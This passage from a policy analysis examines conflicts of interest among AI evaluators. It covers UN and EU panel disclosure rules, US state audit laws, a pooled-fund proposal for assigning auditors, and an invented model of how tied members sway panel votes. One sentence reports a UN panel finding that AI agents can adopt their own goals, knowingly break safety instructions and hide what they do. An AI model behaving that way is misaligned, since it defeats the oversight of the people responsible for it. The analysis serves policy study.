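| Current job at a developer | Barred | Allowed |
| Members' declarations | Published | Required, with no duty to publish |
| Past posts in campaign groups | Candidates must list them | No specific rule |
| Recusal | From meetings, drafting or votes | No rule in the resolution |
| Limits on composition | Three members per country | Two members per nationality or affiliation |

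Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two members from industry, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Neither could sit on the EU panel while in that job. Four members are too few to dominate the UN panel, and they may know things about AI products that academics do not. But the panel can set up working groups, and the resolution does not stop a Google employee from joining one that is writing about Google's models.

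A shortage of experts is a weak excuse for leaving out a stricter rule. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applicants, or about 65 for each seat. Many presumably lacked the necessary expertise, and the UN also had to balance regions and sexes, but it still had far more choice than a developer that needs someone to test a model before release.

The rules are minimal mainly because governments could not agree on better ones. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. Member states set the conflict policies of the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, but the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to devise its policy themselves, although they are panel members who may have conflicts of their own.

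Ties to governments also caused disputes. The negotiators largely agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, but developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and richer countries did not. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. Members serve in a personal capacity, but a government that controls a scientist's job or laboratory can still influence them. The EPA's grant holders posed a milder version of the same problem.

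### The dispute over the UN panel's donors

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and that it contained no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. They also noted that the report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matched the research of some of the panel's best-known members. They wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen its topics, though they did not question those members' integrity.

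Other international bodies handle declarations of interest in several ways. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database and that the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. The UN's climate panel keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the AI panel publish its declarations and have a standing committee and recusal rules. Their own article discloses that Dignum belonged to the UN body that proposed the panel, and the site that published it discloses its funding from the Omidyar Network.

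On 21 September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The UN's earlier FAQ presented disclosure as a way to ensure that the panel's advice "remains impartial and independent". Acknowledging a conflict is a change from that position, though it does not amount to admitting bias. The experiments on advice give little reason to expect disclosure alone to ensure impartiality, especially when readers never see the declarations.

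An investor in OpenAI would have had little reason to welcome the brief. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

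This does not rule out influence, since a donor who also funds work on AI risk might welcome an alarming brief. A reader would need to know which members the donor supported, how much they received, what the donor owned and what it campaigned for to judge which way the money could have pushed the panel. The panel would also have to say who drafted the brief.

Yoshua Bengio, co-president of the organisation LawZero, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel, so two different sets of disclosure rules apply to him. The Commission must publish his declaration for the EU panel, but the General Assembly's resolution does not require the UN to publish the one he made for the UN panel. The UN could publish its panel members' declarations without a new resolution by asking them to agree. Recusal rules would take more work, but the UN panel's leaders already have the authority to write them.

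### Audit laws in US states

American states are regulating AI auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, reviews the state laws passed by October 2026. An independent verification organisation is a licensed body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements.

| Law | Enacted | Who has to comply | Requirement |
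|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | September 2026 | Organisations that want state designation as verifiers | Proof of expertise, independence and documented methods, with designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | September 2026 | AI auditors | Registration with the state by 2029 |
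| Connecticut HB 5222 | May 2026 | Nobody, because the scheme is voluntary | Pilot with up to five approved verifiers |

Only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo an audit. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission the audits and publish summaries from 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research. California's SB 813 sets a test of independence for verifiers, but no developer has to hire one of the designated organisations.

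Illinois requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of the developers. This second requirement is unclear when the developer commissions the audit, since the auditor's fee is itself a financial tie. If the fee counted, no auditor paid by a developer could qualify, so the phrase presumably refers to other ties, such as shares, investments or heavy reliance on one client. A consulting firm that earned 1% of its income from a developer would then pass easily, while a small evaluator that earned half its income from the same developer should fail. Someone will have to set the limit between those two levels.

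Compulsory audits make evaluators less dependent on developers for access. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to give an auditor access every year, whereas METR works inside Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it. But an auditor still has a reason to be lenient if the developer can choose a different one the following year, as polluting plants in Gujarat could before the reform.

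In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This may persuade more companies to volunteer, but it also gives them more reason to look for a lenient verifier. The state's power to choose the approved verifiers is therefore an important safeguard.

AVERI, which specialises in audits, endorsed the bill that became the Illinois law, which will increase demand for audits. This resembles the case of Hendrycks and Gray Swan, but AVERI has less to gain financially because it does not take money from developers and so could not collect the audit fees. It could still gain influence and donations if audits become more important. By the standard that applied to Hendrycks, readers should know about the endorsement when AVERI comments on how well the law is working.

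Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Virginia has commissioned a study of independent verifiers. An Ohio bill, introduced in December 2025, would let the state revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence from the AI industry. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026 but not enacted, would require audits of very large developers every six months. A separate discussion draft has similar aims.

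### Who pays and who chooses

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. They compare the current market to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

This kind of shopping can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three auditors each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. The unsafe model passes 20% of the time if its developer must accept one assigned auditor, but about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³) if the developer can try all three and publish only the best result.

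Under the proposal, a law would make developers pay into a common fund in advance, with fees that depend on the work involved. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would run the fund and assign the work as follows:

1. Evaluators bid by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
2. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and follow recusal rules compares the bids on quality first and cost second. If several evaluators qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
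3. The developer can object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but cannot pick a replacement.
4. The administrator pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings.

Evaluators would also get no extra pay for finding more failures. This rule matters as much as the ban on rewards for favourable results, because a bonus for each fault would encourage evaluators to exaggerate trivial ones. Evaluators also could not sell advice to companies they evaluate. This restriction is borrowed from financial auditing and would affect consulting firms such as Accenture.

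The proposal covers access to evidence as well as money. If a developer refused to hand over evidence that the evaluator's plan called for, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If the evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report that it was unable to reach a conclusion. Withholding records would no longer help a developer pass, and the evaluator would not need to stay on good terms with the company to see its records.

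Parts of this have precedents. American public companies pay compulsory fees to fund the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. But public companies still choose their own auditors, so their example supports compulsory payment but not independent assignment. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over the removal of posts, shows the limits of voluntary funding. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board depends on the company to replenish it.

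Most of the institutions in the proposal do not exist yet, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. The committee would also have a lot of discretion. If its members compare detailed plans, they can favour an evaluator whose likely verdict they prefer, perhaps without realising it. A random draw among the qualified bidders would prevent this, but the best plan would sometimes lose.

### Political and ideological conflicts

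Central funding cannot do much about shared opinions, because it makes little difference who assigns the work if every qualified evaluator holds similar views. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, that evaluators and developers' staff often share networks and ideas about AI risk, and could form an ideological "monoculture".

Kalkar and colleagues consider political and ideological conflicts harder to contain than financial ones, and leave solutions to further research. They accept that evaluators will have opinions, but think those opinions should not determine the findings in advance. Two of their other proposals could help. One would require evaluators to record a plan before testing starts, which gives them less freedom to pick out convenient evidence afterwards. The other would check evaluators' competence as forensic laboratories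 do, by mixing test cases into their ordinary work without telling them which ones are tests.

Organisers could use the same method to look for bias by planting a known fault in some sets of records and leaving others clean. They could then see whether evaluators who fear AI report faults that are not there and whether sceptics miss real ones. This would measure the effect of opinions directly, which no study of AI evaluators has yet done. It would work only for questions with a known answer, such as whether a monitoring system has a particular weakness, and not for forecasts of what a future model will do.

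Kalkar and colleagues would also let lawmakers decide which risks need independent evaluation. This keeps evaluators from promoting their own priorities, but it only moves the dispute over which risks matter to the legislature. Kalkar and colleagues take a side in that dispute, arguing that current laws focus too much on catastrophic risks and too little on everyday harms. Two of them disclose that they run a programme that develops the kind of real-world testing the paper recommends. That interest is no more reason to dismiss the argument than METR's concern about losing control of AI is to dismiss its reports.

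The same disagreement could affect the fund, because a committee that cared most about everyday harms would choose different evaluators from one that feared a loss of control, even if no member had a financial tie. Disclosure and recusal, the safeguards that Kalkar and colleagues propose for the committee, would not correct this. A balance requirement like the one for US federal advisory committees would help more, provided neither developers nor campaign groups decide which views count.

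## Five rules tested on a small pool of evaluators

An invented example can show how many evaluators each kind of rule costs and how much bias it removes. Suppose 60 people are qualified to judge whether a developer's new model is safe to release, and none of them has more than one relevant tie:

- 10 hold shares in the developer or are discussing a job with it;
- 14 left a job at an AI developer within the past two years;
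- 16 receive their pay from donors with holdings in developers;
- 8 work for advocacy groups;
- 12 have no tie.

An organiser wants to run as many seven-person panels at once as possible, because the developer has several models waiting to be evaluated. Nobody can sit on two panels at the same time.

| Rule | Who can take part | Panels at once |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 60 | 8 |
| Exclusion for any tie | 12 | 1 |
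| Recusal for a direct tie to this developer | 50 | 7 |
| Discussion without a vote, with an untied lead and an untied majority | 60, of whom 12 can vote | 3 |
| Balance between opposing ties | 60, of whom 28 get seats | 4 |

A disclosure rule keeps everyone in the pool, including the ten people who could gain or lose money from the verdict. A panel drawn at random from that pool would have five or six members with some kind of tie. Excluding everyone with a tie leaves only enough people for one panel, so no second panel could check its work.

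Recusal for direct ties allows only one fewer panel than disclosure, and it removes the people with the most at stake. If the rule also covered past jobs, and all 14 former employees had worked for this developer, 36 people would remain, enough for five panels. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping such people by hiring them as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. They acknowledge that a lead auditor without ties could then be a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. Making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing, might discourage this.

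When tied members can speak but not vote, each panel needs at least four untied people, so 12 are enough for three panels. But four voters will split evenly 37% of the time if each is about as likely to vote one way as the other. Seating five untied voters and two non-voting members prevents even splits, but reduces the number of panels to two. The definition of a tie affects the number of panels even more. If only the ten direct ties counted, the organiser could staff eight panels.

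The balance rule depends on guesses about which way each tie biases an evaluator. In the table, the eight advocates are all assumed to want stricter regulation and the other 40 people with ties to lean towards developers. This allows four panels of two people from each side and three with no tie. But the 16 people with donor funding are hard to place, because a donor may have interests on both sides. There are enough people for six panels if the organiser treats those 16 as neutral, and for eight if the organiser puts them on the advocates' side.

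### What a ten-point bias does to a majority

The next step is to estimate how much tied members change a panel's verdict. The only detailed rates come from the FDA's drug committees. ACSH's *FDA advisory panels* (2014) reports that members overall voted for the drug 52% of the time, which is close enough to use as the rate for members without ties. Applying the odds ratio of 1.49 for exclusive ties, from Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), raises that rate to about 62%. This fits the overall gap of 10 percentage points that Pham-Kanter, now Kanter, described, as reported in AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*.

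Suppose AI evaluators behave in the same way and vote independently. A panel of seven finds for the developer if at least four members do. With no tied members, the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven favourable votes add up to

35 × 0.52⁴ × 0.48³ + 21 × 0.52⁵ × 0.48² + 7 × 0.52⁶ × 0.48 + 0.52⁷ ≈ 0.54.

The numbers 35, 21 and 7 count the ways to choose which four, five or six members vote in favour.

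With two tied members, the calculation has three parts. Neither of them favours the developer with probability 0.144 (0.38²), exactly one does with probability 0.471, and both do with probability 0.384. The panel then needs at least four, three or two favourable votes from its five untied members, which happens with probability 0.213, 0.537 or 0.837. Multiplying and adding gives

0.144 × 0.213 + 0.471 × 0.537 + 0.384 × 0.837 ≈ 0.61.

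The last column of the next table repeats the calculation for exclusive seats on a company's advisory board, where the odds ratio of 4.97 raises the rate from 52% to 84%. ACSH gives 84% as the rate for everyone tied to a single company, but it matches only the advisory-board result.

| Tied members on the panel | Majority for the developer, typical exclusive tie | Majority for the developer, advisory-board seat |
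|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 54% |
| 1 | 57% | 64% |
| 2 | 61% | 74% |
| 7 | 75% | 98% |

In 100 close reviews, two members with typical ties would change about six verdicts, and seven such members would change about 20. Two members with advisory-board seats would sway the panel almost as much as seven with typical ties, so an organiser who can exclude only a few people should start with those who have the strongest ties.

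Barring tied members from voting may achieve less than it seems to. If five untied members each favour the developer 52% of the time, a majority of them does so 54% of the time. If two tied members who cannot vote persuade the others just enough to raise each voter's rate to 55%, the majority favours the developer 59% of the time, nearly as often as if the two had voted without persuading anyone.

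Balance works well in this model if opposing biases are equally strong. If advocates favour the developer 42% of the time, a panel of two advocates, two developer-tied members and three untied members returns to favouring the developer 54% of the time. If advocates favour the developer only 30% of the time, the panel overcorrects to 47%.

### Where these numbers could mislead

The ten-point gap may be too small for the ten people with shares or job talks, because the FDA may have recused the members with the most severe conflicts. Lurie (2024), in *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH*, compares studying only the members who stayed to judging a sieve by what slipped through. For weaker ties, the gap may be too large. A study that Lurie co-wrote at the FDA found no association between appearance issues and votes, though it was too small to rule one out. Gentilini and colleagues describe the wider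 evidence on members' votes as mixed, so the true gap for some ties could be zero. Every row would then read 54%.

An average can also hide a few votes in which ties matter a great deal. In the FDA committee's 2005 vote on Vioxx, figures reported by the media magazine CJR imply a 54-point gap between members with ties to the makers and the rest. On a clear-cut question, the same odds ratio would make little difference. If members without ties favoured a model 80% of the time, replacing all seven with tied members would raise the chance of a majority from 97% to 99%.

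In the model, the 60 people are interchangeable, but in practice one may understand biological weapons and another may understand how AI models deceive their users. If only two of the 12 untied people had a skill that every panel needed, three panels could still have untied majorities, but one of them would depend on a tied specialist. Cooper and Golec found that expertise fell after Congress limited waivers, which suggests that replacements may also be worse at the job.

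The percentages measure how often a panel favours the developer, not how often it is right. If most of the models under review are safe, 54% may be too low.

### Scattered ties and shared ties

Recusal works best when different evaluators have ties to different developers. Suppose 48 of the 60 evaluators have ties to six developers, eight to each. Recusing the eight with ties to any one developer leaves 52, enough for seven panels, and the eight can review a different developer. Now suppose the same 48 all depend on one foundation that owns shares in all six developers. Recusing them leaves 12 evaluators, enough for only one panel, whichever developer is under review.

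Recusing everyone with ties to a particular company can leave most of a medical panel in place or almost none of it. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* counted companies' ties to the members of panels on common diseases. Eli Lilly had ties to 14 of 46 experts on Alzheimer's disease, so their recusal would have left 32. On a panel on chronic lung disease, AstraZeneca, Boehringer Ingelheim and GSK each had ties to 11 of the 12 members, including the chair, so recusal for ties to any one of these companies would have left only one member.

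Almost all AI evaluators depend on AI companies for access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Recusing every evaluator with this dependence would leave nobody who could do the work.

A shared tie also undermines the usual reason for having a panel. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority choosing between two options is more likely to be right than a single voter if the voters are independent, equally competent and more often right than wrong. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors and systematic biases can reduce or even reverse this advantage. Some correlation is unavoidable, because panellists hear the same evidence and talk to each other. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists both as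 causes, along with strategic voting.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a correlated panel is worth. If *n* people vote and the correlation between any two votes is *γ*, then

effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*).

With a correlation of 0.3, seven votes are worth 2.5 independent ones, and 100 votes are worth only 3.3.

Even a low correlation between members' votes can limit the accuracy of a panel of any size if the shared tie occasionally makes most members wrong. Suppose that in 80% of reviews the tie has no effect and each member is right 70% of the time. In the other 20%, perhaps because the developer has hinted that it may withdraw access, each is right only 40% of the time. The correlation between two members' votes is just 0.06. A panel of seven reaches the right verdict 76% of the time, close to the 78% for independent members with the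 same average accuracy. But a panel of 101 is right only about 80% of the time, whereas 101 independent members would almost always be right. Adding members cannot correct the reviews in which the tie pushes most of them towards the wrong answer. *Odds Law* shows that if each member's accuracy always stayed above half, a large enough panel would still almost always reach the right verdict.

Researchers have not measured how strongly AI evaluators' errors correlate, but they have measured this for AI models acting as voters. The results suggest that adding AI reviewers to a small human pool would be a limited remedy. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how often the majority would be wrong in a vote among an unlimited number of models that are each right 80% of the time. Across the range of correlations found between openly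 available models from different families, the majority would be wrong 21% to 90% as often as a single model.

### Evaluators from outside the pool

The most direct remedy is to recruit outsiders who do not share the tie. Two extra untied people would allow a second panel under the rule that excludes every tie, and four extra would allow a fourth panel under the rule that requires an untied majority. Besides statisticians and auditors, an organiser could recruit professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills. Brundage and colleagues propose extra training for them. The organiser would have to check that the same foundations do not fund their laboratories.

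Whether outsiders improve the panel's overall accuracy depends on their skill. In the access-threat example, replacing three of the seven members with outsiders who are right 65% of the time in every review raises overall accuracy from 76% to 78%. If the outsiders are right only 60% of the time, overall accuracy falls to 74%. Even then, the panel does better in the reviews where the tie matters, reaching the right verdict 47% of the time instead of 29%. An organiser who mainly fears a failure under pressure from the developer might accept the lower overall accuracy.

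Choosing evaluators who think differently could also help. *More, better or different?* (2024) raises the possibility that jurors with different basic moral outlooks would make less correlated decisions, but leaves the question open. Evaluators who disagree about AI risk would still share a need for access, but they might be less likely to all respond to it in the same way.

Written dissents preserve information that a vote count leaves out. If one member of seven thinks a test was invalid, readers learn little from a six-to-one verdict, but another expert can check a written explanation of the objection. Members should write down their first opinion before the discussion, so that a confident colleague cannot sway all of them at once. People may also find it easier to write a dissent than to voice one. Sean Tunis, who worked on Medicare's expert committee, said at a conference covered by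 AJMC that experts would share doubts about the evidence in private but almost none would do so at a microphone. The committee switched from yes-or-no questions to ratings, which let members express doubt without voting against anyone. Neither method helps when all seven members miss the same problem, because then nobody dissents.

A repeat evaluation, like the surprise checks in Gujarat, can catch such a blind spot only if the second team does not share it. In the access example, two panels from the same pool would both reach the wrong verdict 11% of the time, compared with 6% if their errors were unrelated. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor with equivalent access redo an audit, and tracking how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. They estimate, very roughly, that even a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so repeating every one in full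 would be expensive. An organiser could instead repeat a random sample, using a second team whose funding and access come from elsewhere, such as a government institute with the legal power to demand records.
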